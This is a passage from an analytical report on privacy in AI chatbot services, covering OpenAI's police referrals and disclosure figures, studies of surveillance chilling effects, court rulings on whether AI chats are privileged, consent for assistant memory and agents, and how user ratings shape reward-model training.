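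OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories to support this. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a Brazilian farmer whom authorities accuse of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

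OpenAI may have saved the boy's life, but his father may never have meant what he typed. The father's lawyer denies his client's guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the father's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If true, the objection is serious, because the replies could show whether a message was part of a plan, part of a story or a response to something ChatGPT had suggested. Judging by the dates, the father's detention began around June 20, so this referral was probably not among the 200.

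The police can also demand chats. OpenAI reports how many requests it received in the second half of 2025 and how many led it to disclose data. For 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* web page gives only the number of requests.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | Of these, led to disclosure | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, such as a search warrant for chats or files | 75 | 62 | 146 |
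| Other data, such as a subpoena for a name or payment details | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Emergency, where someone may die or be seriously hurt | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Requests for content almost doubled from one half-year to the next. That count excludes American national security requests, which OpenAI could report only as a range, between 0 and 249 for late 2025. Prosecutors who obtain a chat can try to use it in court, as they did in the Heppner case.

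In early 2026 governments asked OpenAI for content about 73 times a quarter, far fewer than the 200 or more referrals OpenAI made from July to September. A ChatGPT user who writes about violence may therefore be more likely to come to police attention through a referral from OpenAI than through a government request. The comparison is rough because one request can cover several accounts and the periods differ. Both figures are far smaller than the 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation that OpenAI sent to an American clearing house in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it.

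### What people post after alarming news

News can only change the behaviour of people who hear it, and in DuckDuckGo's survey only a quarter of Americans knew that courts or the police can subpoena chats. People who discuss chatbots online are probably better informed. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users’ Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, collected about 2.5 million posts written between December 2022 and July 2024 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They used software to find 30,240 posts about security or privacy and sort them by concern. They then tested whether the daily number of posts about each concern changed after any of 38 events, using data from the seven weeks before and after each one.

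Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT over data protection in late March 2023 caused a peak in posts about the GDPR. A bug that showed people the titles of strangers' chats led to more posts about security and personal data. Reports that Samsung employees had leaked company secrets to ChatGPT prompted more people to write about confidential business information.

More posts do not necessarily mean more worry. Some people who wrote about the Italian ban supported it, while others called the privacy rules "stupid". The bug and the ban also happened in the same month, so their seven-week windows largely overlapped, and the analysis could not fully separate their effects.

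The posts also can't show what people stopped telling ChatGPT. One user who found unfamiliar chats in their history planned to delete the account, and others recommended running a model on one's own computer. But Ali and colleagues also found resigned people, including one who thought anyone with a phone was having their data harvested anyway. Another user expected OpenAI to "almost certainly and immediately comply" with a government subpoena. This expectation was a little too confident, since the company disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests and 65% of requests for other data in late 2025.

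### Wikipedia reading after the Snowden leaks

The best evidence that news of surveillance changes what people look up is from before chatbots became popular. Newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about American government surveillance in June 2013. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. The Department of Homeland Security had published a list of keywords related to terrorism, and the articles matched them. The analysis fitted a line to the visits before the leaks and another to those after:

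visits = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the leaks

Here "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on. The number c measures any sudden jump or fall, and d measures any change in the trend. If people were avoiding these articles, c should be negative, and d should be negative too if the effect grew over time.

| English Wikipedia articles | Fall in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
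| 48 on terrorism | Over 30% | No significant change |
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | Just under 25% | Growth turned into decline |
| The 30 on terrorism that people rated most sensitive | 26% | Growth turned into decline |
| Domestic security agencies and related subjects | 19%, not significant | No significant change |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | Very small, not significant | No sign of an effect |
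| All of Wikipedia | 15% | Still growing |

Penney concludes that the leaks caused an immediate chilling effect and possibly a permanent one. The evidence for the immediate effect is fairly convincing, though the effect is smaller than the first figures suggest. Visits to the whole of Wikipedia fell by 15% in the same month, so the drop for the terrorism articles was about 10 percentage points larger than the drop for the whole site.

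The comparison with articles on domestic security is less clear. Visits to the terrorism articles fell 26% and visits to the domestic security articles fell 19%, which is not very different, even though only the first fall was statistically significant. When Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's visits to resemble the last month's, the falls were 25% and 7%, which is much better evidence that readers were avoiding terrorism in particular. Some of the fall in June may also have been fading interest after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which probably drew readers to articles about terrorism that spring.

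The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker, because it depends on leaving out the article on Hamas. Visits to that article rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Excluding a spike caused by war is reasonable, but with the article included, the later trend did not change significantly.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, praises the study's care but notes that it counted only visits from desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. This shift might explain part of the long decline. It would also make the comparison with the whole of Wikipedia unfair, because Penney's total covered all platforms. But the security and infrastructure articles should have lost desktop readers too, and they showed no similar decline.

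Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring what people did online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That is below the midpoint of 3, so a typical person thought they probably wouldn't avoid the subjects, though Penney treats it as a sign that people would. The result could still be consistent with a fall of 10%, which needs only a minority to stay away.

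### Web searches after the same leaks

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had already looked for a similar effect in Google searches. They used Google Trends to follow 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013, and had people rate how sensitive each term was. According to Priceonomics, the list combined words that a Homeland Security agency used to monitor social media with about 50 that were more neutral.

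Searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%, according to Penney. Some people reported that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration". It describes a small but definite fall in searches that might interest the government, in the United States but not elsewhere. Priceonomics reports that Americans did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches such as "escorts", although users abroad did. If so, Americans were worried about the government in particular and had not become more private in general.

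Google Trends shows a term's share of all searches, not the number of searches. If people search for "dirty bomb" 100 times a month while all searches rise from 100,000 to 105,000, the term's share falls by about 5% even though nobody is avoiding it. The neutral terms partly control for this, because their shares should fall too. Wikipedia's counts don't have this problem, which is one reason Penney preferred them.

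The studies also disagree about how long the effect lasted. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* says that the fall in Google searches lasted only a few months, whereas Penney found a decline on Wikipedia that lasted over a year. Public attention also faded. Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* found that searches about the NSA, the agency at the centre of the leaks, rose enormously and then began to fall fairly quickly.

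The two studies make it likely that some people avoided some subjects for a while. The effect seems to have been modest, like that of the reminders about tracking in Festic and colleagues' experiment. It might be smaller among people who need help from a chatbot, because they would lose more by avoiding a subject than a curious reader loses by skipping an article on dirty bombs. But it might be larger, because a chat is tied to an account and, unlike a visit to an encyclopedia, can contain a confession.

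Snowden's 2013 leaks revealed more surveillance than most people had suspected, while the first reports about the Tumbler Ridge shooter revealed that OpenAI had kept a concern to itself. That may have reassured some users, though the later news about referrals could have had the opposite effect. No published study appears to have examined what people told ChatGPT before and after either piece of news.

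Such a study is about to become harder. In the same October post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end a chat if a user seemed fixated on seriously harming someone. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. If people ask fewer questions about violence in 2027, they may be afraid of the police or may just have found that ChatGPT no longer answers.

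### Why monitoring depends on candour

A company can detect a plan in its chats only if someone types it. If n people are planning violence, t is the share who tell the assistant and d is the share of those whom the company detects, then monitoring finds

n × t × d

people. Making the monitoring stricter raises d, but if users hear about it, t may fall. Suppose 100 people are planning violence, 40% of them tell the assistant, and the company detects half of those, or 20 people. A stricter system that detects 75% would find 30 if nobody changed their behaviour. But if the share who tell the assistant drops to 25%, it finds only about 19, fewer than before. In this example, the stricter system does worse whenever that share falls below about 27%.

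Finding fewer people would not matter if those who stopped mentioning their plans had given them up. Visible monitoring might deter some of them. Others might keep the plan and stop mentioning it, or use a model on their own computer, where no company can see what they type. Ali and colleagues found users who preferred such models for privacy, but that doesn't show that dangerous people switch to them. There appears to be no evidence on how many would give up their plans and how many would only hide them.

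Ending a chat automatically involves the same trade-off. It may interrupt someone who is working themselves up to an attack, but it also ends a conversation in which ChatGPT could have suggested help and a reviewer could have seen the danger growing.

### For and against telling the police

Tumbler Ridge is the obvious argument for referral. Someone planning violence may tell an assistant and nobody else, so the company may be the only one able to warn the victims. Even professions that depend on confidentiality limit it. In many American states, for example, a therapist may or must warn others when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It would be strange to require more secrecy from a chatbot company than from a therapist.

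The best reply is that the Tumbler Ridge case looks clear only in hindsight. People know about this account because a massacre followed. OpenAI may have closed many similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone, and the public doesn't know how many. If there were 999 of them, reporting every account would have sent the police to 999 harmless people for one chance of preventing the attack. Even then, the police might not have been able to act on a chat from eight months before the attack. Reviewers also have only the text to judge from, unlike a therapist, who has met the patient.

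This reply is a reason not to lower the threshold for referral each time it misses someone, though it doesn't show that OpenAI should ignore an explicit and credible threat. How strong a reason it is depends on how often referrals are mistaken and how often they prevent violence. The public evidence on both questions is little more than two news stories.

One argument for confidentiality is that some people write about violence because it frightens them. A new mother, for example, may have unwanted thoughts about hurting her baby but no intention of acting on them. To get useful advice she has to describe the thoughts, and the description may look like a threat. If she expects the police to hear of it, she may tell nobody. One Reddit user quoted by Ali and colleagues complained that psychologists have rules for handling what patients tell them, while OpenAI can use everything for training.

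Defenders of police referral can answer that she has almost nothing to fear. OpenAI says that staff read flagged messages in context and that it refers only imminent, credible risks to the police. Two hundred referrals in three months is very few for a service as large as ChatGPT. If she is accurately informed, she should ask.

But she will act on the risk as she sees it. If she values advice at 5 and counts losing her child as a loss of 10,000, then under the privacy calculus she will stay silent when she thinks the chance of losing her child is above 1 in 2,000, even if she feels no shame in front of a machine. A single frightening news story could easily put her estimate above that. This is a good reason to think that rare referrals could silence many people, but nobody has measured whether they do. Nobody knows how many of these people would find help elsewhere, or how good the chatbot's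 help would have been.

On present evidence, reporting only a narrow set of chats seems easier to defend than reporting every worrying chat or none. This policy would harm candour least if people knew roughly which chats would be reported, and in particular that they would not be reported for describing an unwanted thought. OpenAI can't be completely precise about what it reports, since a dangerous user could read the same explanation.

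OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. Those figures would help, as would a count of what the police found when they followed up. It would be even more useful to know how many people OpenAI banned for violence without telling the police, and how many of them later hurt someone.

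## Informed consent and permission

Everyone who uses a chat service has agreed to its terms, including any that let the provider pass chats to the police. *Informed consent*, a standard from medicine and research on human subjects, also requires that the person receive the relevant facts, understand them, choose freely and be able to withdraw later.

Providers come closest to meeting the first requirement, since they publish most of the relevant facts, even if few people read them. Users' understanding is much weaker, as the survey answers about training and deletion showed.

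Using ChatGPT is voluntary, but consumers can't bargain over the terms, and someone without a doctor may have nowhere else to ask about a lump. Users can only partly withdraw their consent, because opting out or deleting a chat doesn't undo earlier training.

It would be unreasonable to expect people to understand a chat service as well as a patient should understand an operation. Many chats are about recipes or spreadsheets, for which a vague idea of the terms is enough. But the same agreement at sign-up also covers disclosures the user didn't expect to make, such as confessing to an affair eight months later.

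### United States v. Heppner

A criminal case in New York shows what a court can infer from that click. Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after receiving a grand jury subpoena and knowing he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. When FBI agents arrested him in November, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these chats. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged, meaning that prosecutors could not read them.

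On February 10, 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could. Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that are confidential and made to get legal advice. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, found that the chats lacked at least two of these three elements:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim.
- The chats were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected what they typed and what Claude replied, and that it might disclose data to third parties, including government authorities.
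- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers.

Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff wrote that if they had, Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, as an accountant hired by a lawyer can. Heppner's other claim, under the *work product doctrine*, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit or trial, also failed because his lawyers had not directed him to use Claude. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he created them.

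Rakoff added that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he would have given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. By that reasoning, a client who pastes her lawyer's email into a chatbot for help understanding it may lose the privilege for that email.

### Notice and understanding

The FBI found the documents in Heppner's home, not through Anthropic, but the privacy policy still mattered because of what it permitted. Rakoff wrote that it "clearly puts Claude's users on notice" that Anthropic might disclose their data in connection with litigation, even without a subpoena. Notice here means that a user could have found the information. The opinion does not discuss whether Heppner had read the policy, what he thought happened to his chats, or whether he had opted out of training.

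The opinion also describes Anthropic as using people's chats to "train" Claude, citing a policy from February 2025. Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless the user had sent feedback. If a federal judge can read the policy and conclude that Anthropic trained on more chats than it did, ordinary users will probably struggle to understand the policy too.

Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, considers a user who uploads privileged papers without having read the AI company's policy and doesn't know that the company may train on her data or share it. Debevoise thinks the ruling leaves room for her to keep the privilege if she can show that a human was extremely unlikely to see her data, though proving this could be very hard.

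In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) accept the result but think Rakoff should have stopped once he had found that Claude was not a lawyer. Google and Microsoft have similar terms for their online office software, so his reasoning about confidentiality could also expose documents that clients write or store there. Other courts have given more weight to what users expect. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court held that Google's terms did not extinguish a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government.

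They also object on grounds of cost. A client who pays a human interpreter $50 to $150 an hour to help her talk to her lawyer keeps the privilege, but one who uses an AI translator might lose it because of terms she never read and could not negotiate. Rakoff's case did not involve translation, so this is a prediction about how later courts could use the ruling.

One argument for relying on the policy is that a judge can read it much more easily than find out what a defendant believed at the time. Another is that a test based only on belief would, oddly, protect people who hadn't read the policy but not those who had. Curl and Kshirsagar's test mostly avoids this problem because it is based on what the person did. Its factors are whether they prepared the material for their lawyer, whether it reveals privileged conversations, and whether they took reasonable steps to keep it confidential.

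### Courts that protected people's chats

Four courts in civil cases had protected people's chats by mid-June 2026, according to a law firm's review of the rulings, *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026).

| Case | Court | Who used the assistant | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heppner, February 10 | Federal, New York | Criminal defendant with lawyers | Not protected |
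| Warner v. Gilbarco, February 10 | Federal, Michigan | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected |
| Morgan v. V2X, March 30 | Federal, Colorado | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, but he had to name the AI tool |
| Tate v. Legacy, June 3 | Texas Business Court | Business litigant with lawyers | Mostly protected, but it had to list the other side's documents it had shared with ChatGPT |
| Assini v. Hayward, June 4 | New York trial court | Defendant without a lawyer | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed |

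These four rulings concern work product, which is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. Telling an outsider can end the privilege, but work product usually stays protected unless the person discloses it to an opponent or makes an opponent much more likely to get it. A court could therefore agree with Rakoff about Anthropic's policy and still protect a litigant's chats. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to different circumstances.

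The Colorado ruling does conflict with Heppner, though, on what users may reasonably expect. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, held that people can reasonably expect some privacy from these tools even when they know a company collects and stores what they type. She compared chatbots to Gmail, whose users do not give up all confidentiality just because Google holds their messages. She added that chatbots encourage people to confide by simulating empathy, and cited research showing that people often do so without understanding what happens to the information. She thus counted users' limited understanding in their favour, whereas Rakoff did not consider it.

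She was stricter about other people's information, and in the same order barred Morgan from putting his former employer's confidential documents into ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found the Colorado reasoning persuasive and blocked a subpoena for a man's prompts, uploads and replies about the lawsuit. All four rulings help people who are preparing for litigation. If someone told ChatGPT about their drinking with no lawsuit in mind, and the chat later mattered in a custody case, the work product doctrine would not protect it.

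### What makes sharing chats seem acceptable

The 300 American ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* each judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody had shared their conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details: who received the chats (such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company), in which country, for what purpose (such as advertising or fighting terrorism), which chats they were, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether software had removed identifying details. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them.

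The researchers found no detectable effect of recipient, purpose, country or type of chat, although contextual integrity implies that recipient and purpose should matter a great deal. Only the safeguards made a difference, as shown in the table, which compares each scenario with one in which the user had consented in advance and the chats were anonymous and free of identifying details.

| Change to the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
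|---|---|---|
| User told about the collection but not asked | −0.4 (could be chance) | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| User neither asked nor told | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Chats not anonymous | −1.4 | +1.1 (could be chance) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |

Not telling people raised concern the most, and leaving in identifying details raised it almost as much. Telling people reduced concern about as much as asking their permission, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the right to refuse is central to consent.

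All of these effects are small. With every safeguard in place, sharing all of one's chats with an American hospital to improve people's experience with AI scored 41.4 for appropriateness, still below the midpoint. Removing all three safeguards would lower that to

41.4 − 4.2 − 1.4 − 2.0 = 33.8.

Participants mostly disliked the sharing, whatever the details. They may also have stopped reading closely. A typical participant finished the whole survey in about 17 minutes, including 60 ratings of scenarios that differed by a few words. Some of the randomly combined scenarios made little sense, such as a hospital wanting chats in order to fight terrorism. The finding about countries is also doubtful because, in the published results for appropriateness, the figures for China and the European Union repeat those for two of the recipients, probably through a copying error.

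The researchers also asked people how willing they would be to give a chatbot access to other data. The figures are average scores from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), not percentages of people.

| Data | For more personal answers | For a premium subscription worth $200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Contents of their device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
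| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

Participants rated chats as more sensitive than email but were far more willing to give a chatbot access to the chats. This makes sense if they care about where information goes, because the chatbot company already has their chats but not their email. The paper describes people as "uniformly" rejecting such access, but individual answers varied widely and some people were evidently willing. Agreeing in a survey is also different from clicking "connect" when an assistant offers to find a lost booking.

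### Permission to keep, use and mention a memory

Nearly all the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied were saved without the user asking, so users had at most given permission by leaving a setting on. Even asking an assistant to remember something does not settle what it may do with the information later.

*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) distinguishes three permissions: to keep information, to use it in a particular situation, and to mention it openly. The researchers interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One participant wanted a passing mood kept for a week at most, or not at all. The same person had opened a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of a new task, but the companion brought the problem in anyway. Another was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?" because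 of a low mood two days earlier.

In each case, the participant had supplied accurate information. But people disclose things for a purpose and at a particular time, and they can't foresee every later use. A man who tells an assistant in March that he is depressed, so that it will help him write to his doctor, has not considered whether it should use that information in June, when he asks which jobs to apply for.

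Memory exists for the assistant to use, so anyone who switches it on has arguably agreed to the occasional clumsy reminder. Guo and colleagues' participants also complained when an assistant failed to use what they had told it. Asking permission each time would be tiresome, and the question can do the harm it is meant to prevent, because asking "May I bring up your father's illness?" already brings it up.

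It is harder to notice when an assistant uses information without mentioning it. If the man tells the assistant never to mention his depression, it could obey and still recommend only undemanding jobs because of it. Guo and colleagues argue that telling an assistant not to raise a subject does not give it permission to use that subject covertly. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" does not make clear whether ChatGPT may still use the information.

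The researchers turned the interviews into instructions for a model. Before using a memory, the model should check whether it is still true and about the right person, whether the user allows its use, whether it would improve the reply, whether this is the right moment, and how much can be inferred from it. The model then ignores the memory, uses it silently, mentions it or asks first. Guo and colleagues tested these instructions on 80 invented situations with five models. Two other language models compared the replies with those produced using a short, basic prompt, and preferred the replies from the new instructions by 15 and 23 percentage points overall.

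No users judged the replies, so the results do not show that people would prefer them. Much of the gain may have come from the longer prompt's general advice about conversation. On two of the five models, the researchers compared the full instructions with a version that lacked only the rules about memory. The full instructions scored about 6 and 8 points higher, compared with an advantage of roughly 20 on the same models in the main test. The instructions also cannot guarantee that the model ignores a memory, because it still receives every memory it is instructed to ignore.

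### Agents that read mail and files

An *agent* is an assistant that carries out tasks by itself, such as finding an invoice in someone's mail and paying it. Phones ask for permission either when the user installs an app or when the app first wants something, such as the camera. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) explains why both methods work badly for agents. Nobody knows at installation which data a future request will need, and an agent that keeps stopping to ask is much less useful. The researchers used short scenarios to study people's preferences about sharing data, and argue for software that grants or refuses permission on the user's behalf.

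Software that predicts whether a user would let an agent use a piece of data would have to be very accurate. Suppose the agent makes 40 such decisions a day and the software predicts the user's answer correctly 95% of the time. It would average two mistakes a day. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Asking the user about only the doubtful or most sensitive cases would help if the software can identify them.

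A correct prediction is still not quite consent, because the user has not considered the request and may never learn of it. The prediction may also repeat a mistake behind the user's past choices. In the hotel-booking interviews, for instance, people left OpenAI out of their drawings of where the data went. Software that learned from their choices might predict that they would share their travel plans with OpenAI, when they had only thought about sharing them with Expedia.

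Email and files also contain other people's information. A woman who connects her inbox to an assistant can consent for herself, but the friend who wrote to her about his divorce hasn't consented and probably won't find out.

### Notices, temporary chats and a legal privilege

A short notice at the moment of sharing would at least reach people when they know what they are about to disclose. Many American bills in 2026 would require repeated notices during a conversation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*. Earlier laws in California and New York focused on telling users that they are talking to an AI. Most ChatGPT users already know this, and the disclosure doesn't cover what is stored.

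There is little evidence that notices improve understanding. The panel that flagged sensitive details led some people to remove them, but a person can delete a phone number without learning where the message goes. Festic and colleagues' reminders changed how comfortable people felt more than what they believed, and many of Malki and colleagues' participants misjudged what opting out would do even while looking at a settings screen. A better test would show a notice to a random half of users, then ask both groups to say who could read their last message and for how long.

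People also learn to click past repeated notices, and a frightening notice may deter someone from asking for help they need. Rules that require companies to display notices may face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment.

Temporary chats instead make the service behave more as some users already imagine it does. They do not help people who regret a disclosure afterwards. The name could also mislead users, as a chatbot's promise to forget misled one participant in Cox and colleagues' experiment into thinking that nobody was storing the conversation.

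A legal privilege would protect the chats whether or not users understood the policy. Arizona's *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a conversation with an AI privileged if the same conversation with a human professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, would have been. According to News From The States, its sponsor, Kolodin, argued that people need "a full and frank conversation" to get the best medical or legal advice. A committee approved the bill 6–0, but the legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists it as dead as of June 14. The bill would not have helped Heppner even if it had passed, because federal courts apply federal privilege law in criminal trials.

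An essay in Harvard's JOLT Digest opposes such a privilege. The Supreme Court has never created one merely because a kind of conversation is common or feels intimate. The essay's test is whether confidentiality is necessary to sustain a relationship that society values. Rakoff likewise found no trusting human relationship between a user and Claude. Supporters reply that people who fear disclosure will not ask for help. That is plausible, but none of the evidence on chilling effects shows how many of these people would ask for help if a privilege existed.

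A privilege would also be hard to reconcile with how the services work. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that a credible privilege might require providers to be technically unable, or legally forbidden, to read protected chats. It would need exceptions for crime and imminent threats, but a provider that cannot read the chats could not detect either. Users would also have to know which chats qualified. Someone who heard on the news that "AI chats are now privileged" could come away with a more dangerous misconception than they had before, and confess to something the rule didn't cover.

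Some lawmakers want to restrict what companies may do, regardless of what users have agreed to. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a proposal to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. The ban would protect even users who have never opened a privacy policy. OpenAI already says it does not sell users' data, so for ChatGPT the ban would mainly make that promise legally binding. A ban on sales alone would still let a provider train on a user's test results or keep them in its memory.

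## User feedback used in training

Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can allow a company to train on the whole conversation. The company can also use the rating to teach later models which answers people like, but this works well only if ratings fairly reflect what people think. People who believe they are training the system may rate differently, and those who fear that a stranger will read the chat may not rate it at all.

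### From a click to a reward model

In preference training, a person typically sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The company uses many of these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. The company then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. Paid raters make many of the comparisons, but by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes asked ordinary users to make them too.

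A thumbs-down on a single answer can help train a model even though it doesn't compare two answers. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained reward models on false statements that ChatGPT users had reported, along with further comparisons. GPT-4 then produced made-up facts less often than GPT-3.5 had.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

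P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the chance the model gave to the answer the person chose. If A is one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 when someone picks A and 1.31 when someone picks B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more.

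Suppose 100 people compare two answers, A and B, and 70 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If 10 of those 70 people like A better but choose B because they think the AI should learn to be more polite, the gap falls by about half, to ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Someone who sees only the recorded choices can't tell that those 10 people liked A better.

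The formula allows for error by giving the worse answer some chance of being picked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a version that also estimates how reliable each rater is. This version can give less weight to a person who clicks at random, but it can't correct a habit that most raters share, such as favouring the fairer answer because an AI is learning from the choice. Both versions assume that people choose based on the answers in front of them, not on how they expect their choice to be used.

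### Rejecting unfair offers to train an AI

Economists often study fairness with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. The researchers told some players that their choices would train an AI to make proposals, and told the others nothing about training. In all five experiments, the players who thought they were training an AI changed how they played so that it would propose fair splits.

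An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two such experiments. In one, 213 people each accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. About half the players learned at the start that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. These players rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the others did, but no more of the fair ones.

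These players might have given up money because a fairer AI would pay them more next time. Treiman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 335 people and added a group whose AI would play only against other people. That group gave up money by rejecting unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, even though only others would benefit. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than players who knew of no training.

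Players gave up little by rejecting unfair offers. They received a bonus of 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen. The chance of that was 1 in 24, which makes the average cost about 0.6 cents. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis news release about the five experiments, puts the cost of fairness at "a few bucks", far more than anyone lost in these two. People accept more unfair offers when the stakes are high, so the effect might shrink or vanish if rejecting an offer cost a day's wages.

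Some of the effect may also have come from feeling watched rather than from wanting to teach the AI. In every round, players in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam with a note that the offer would train an AI, while the other players saw no webcam. People who feel watched may refuse a mean offer to look principled. A group that saw the webcam but knew of no training would have separated the two explanations.

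Some of the change lasted. In the 2024 paper, Treiman and colleagues invited people back to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained an AI the first time kept playing the new way, which the researchers attributed to habit. Players may also have wanted to be consistent, or may not have fully believed that the training had stopped.

These players may hardly have thought about what they were teaching the AI. Kool, one of the researchers, said in the university's release that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that people "could just be taking the easy way out". Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this with an AI that would learn to respond to proposals instead of making them. For people who would later make proposals to that AI, the profitable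 plan was to accept low offers, because they would get the money now and train the AI to accept low offers from them later. Players rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign of intuition, though somebody who deliberately wanted to train an AI to reject unfair offers would have done the same.

None of the players in the 2023 experiments knew how the AI would learn from them. It might have learned to copy them, to offer what they would accept, or to earn as much as possible for itself. The players had to act on their own beliefs about how training worked, and a player with different beliefs might reasonably have made the opposite choice.

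Whether the training groups' answers were distorted depends on what a developer wants to learn. They are misleading as a guide to how people divide money when nothing else depends on it. But they may be a better guide to how people want an AI to behave than the answers of players who knew nothing about the training, because the training groups were answering that question. People can want a machine to be fairer than they are themselves. A developer can't tell from a rating alone whether someone was showing how they would act or how they want an AI to act.

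Goergen and colleagues found that people describe themselves differently when an AI will assess them. In the ultimatum game, people also acted differently when an AI would only learn from them and they had no place or prize to win.

### Liking songs they hate

Recommendation services have had this problem for longer than chatbots. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so nothing listeners did affected what they heard next. Only their beliefs about the study differed, with half expecting personal recommendations at the end and the other half thinking it was about the tastes of the general population.

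Before the second session, the researchers told some listeners that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest nothing new. The first group clicked like or dislike on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the second group.

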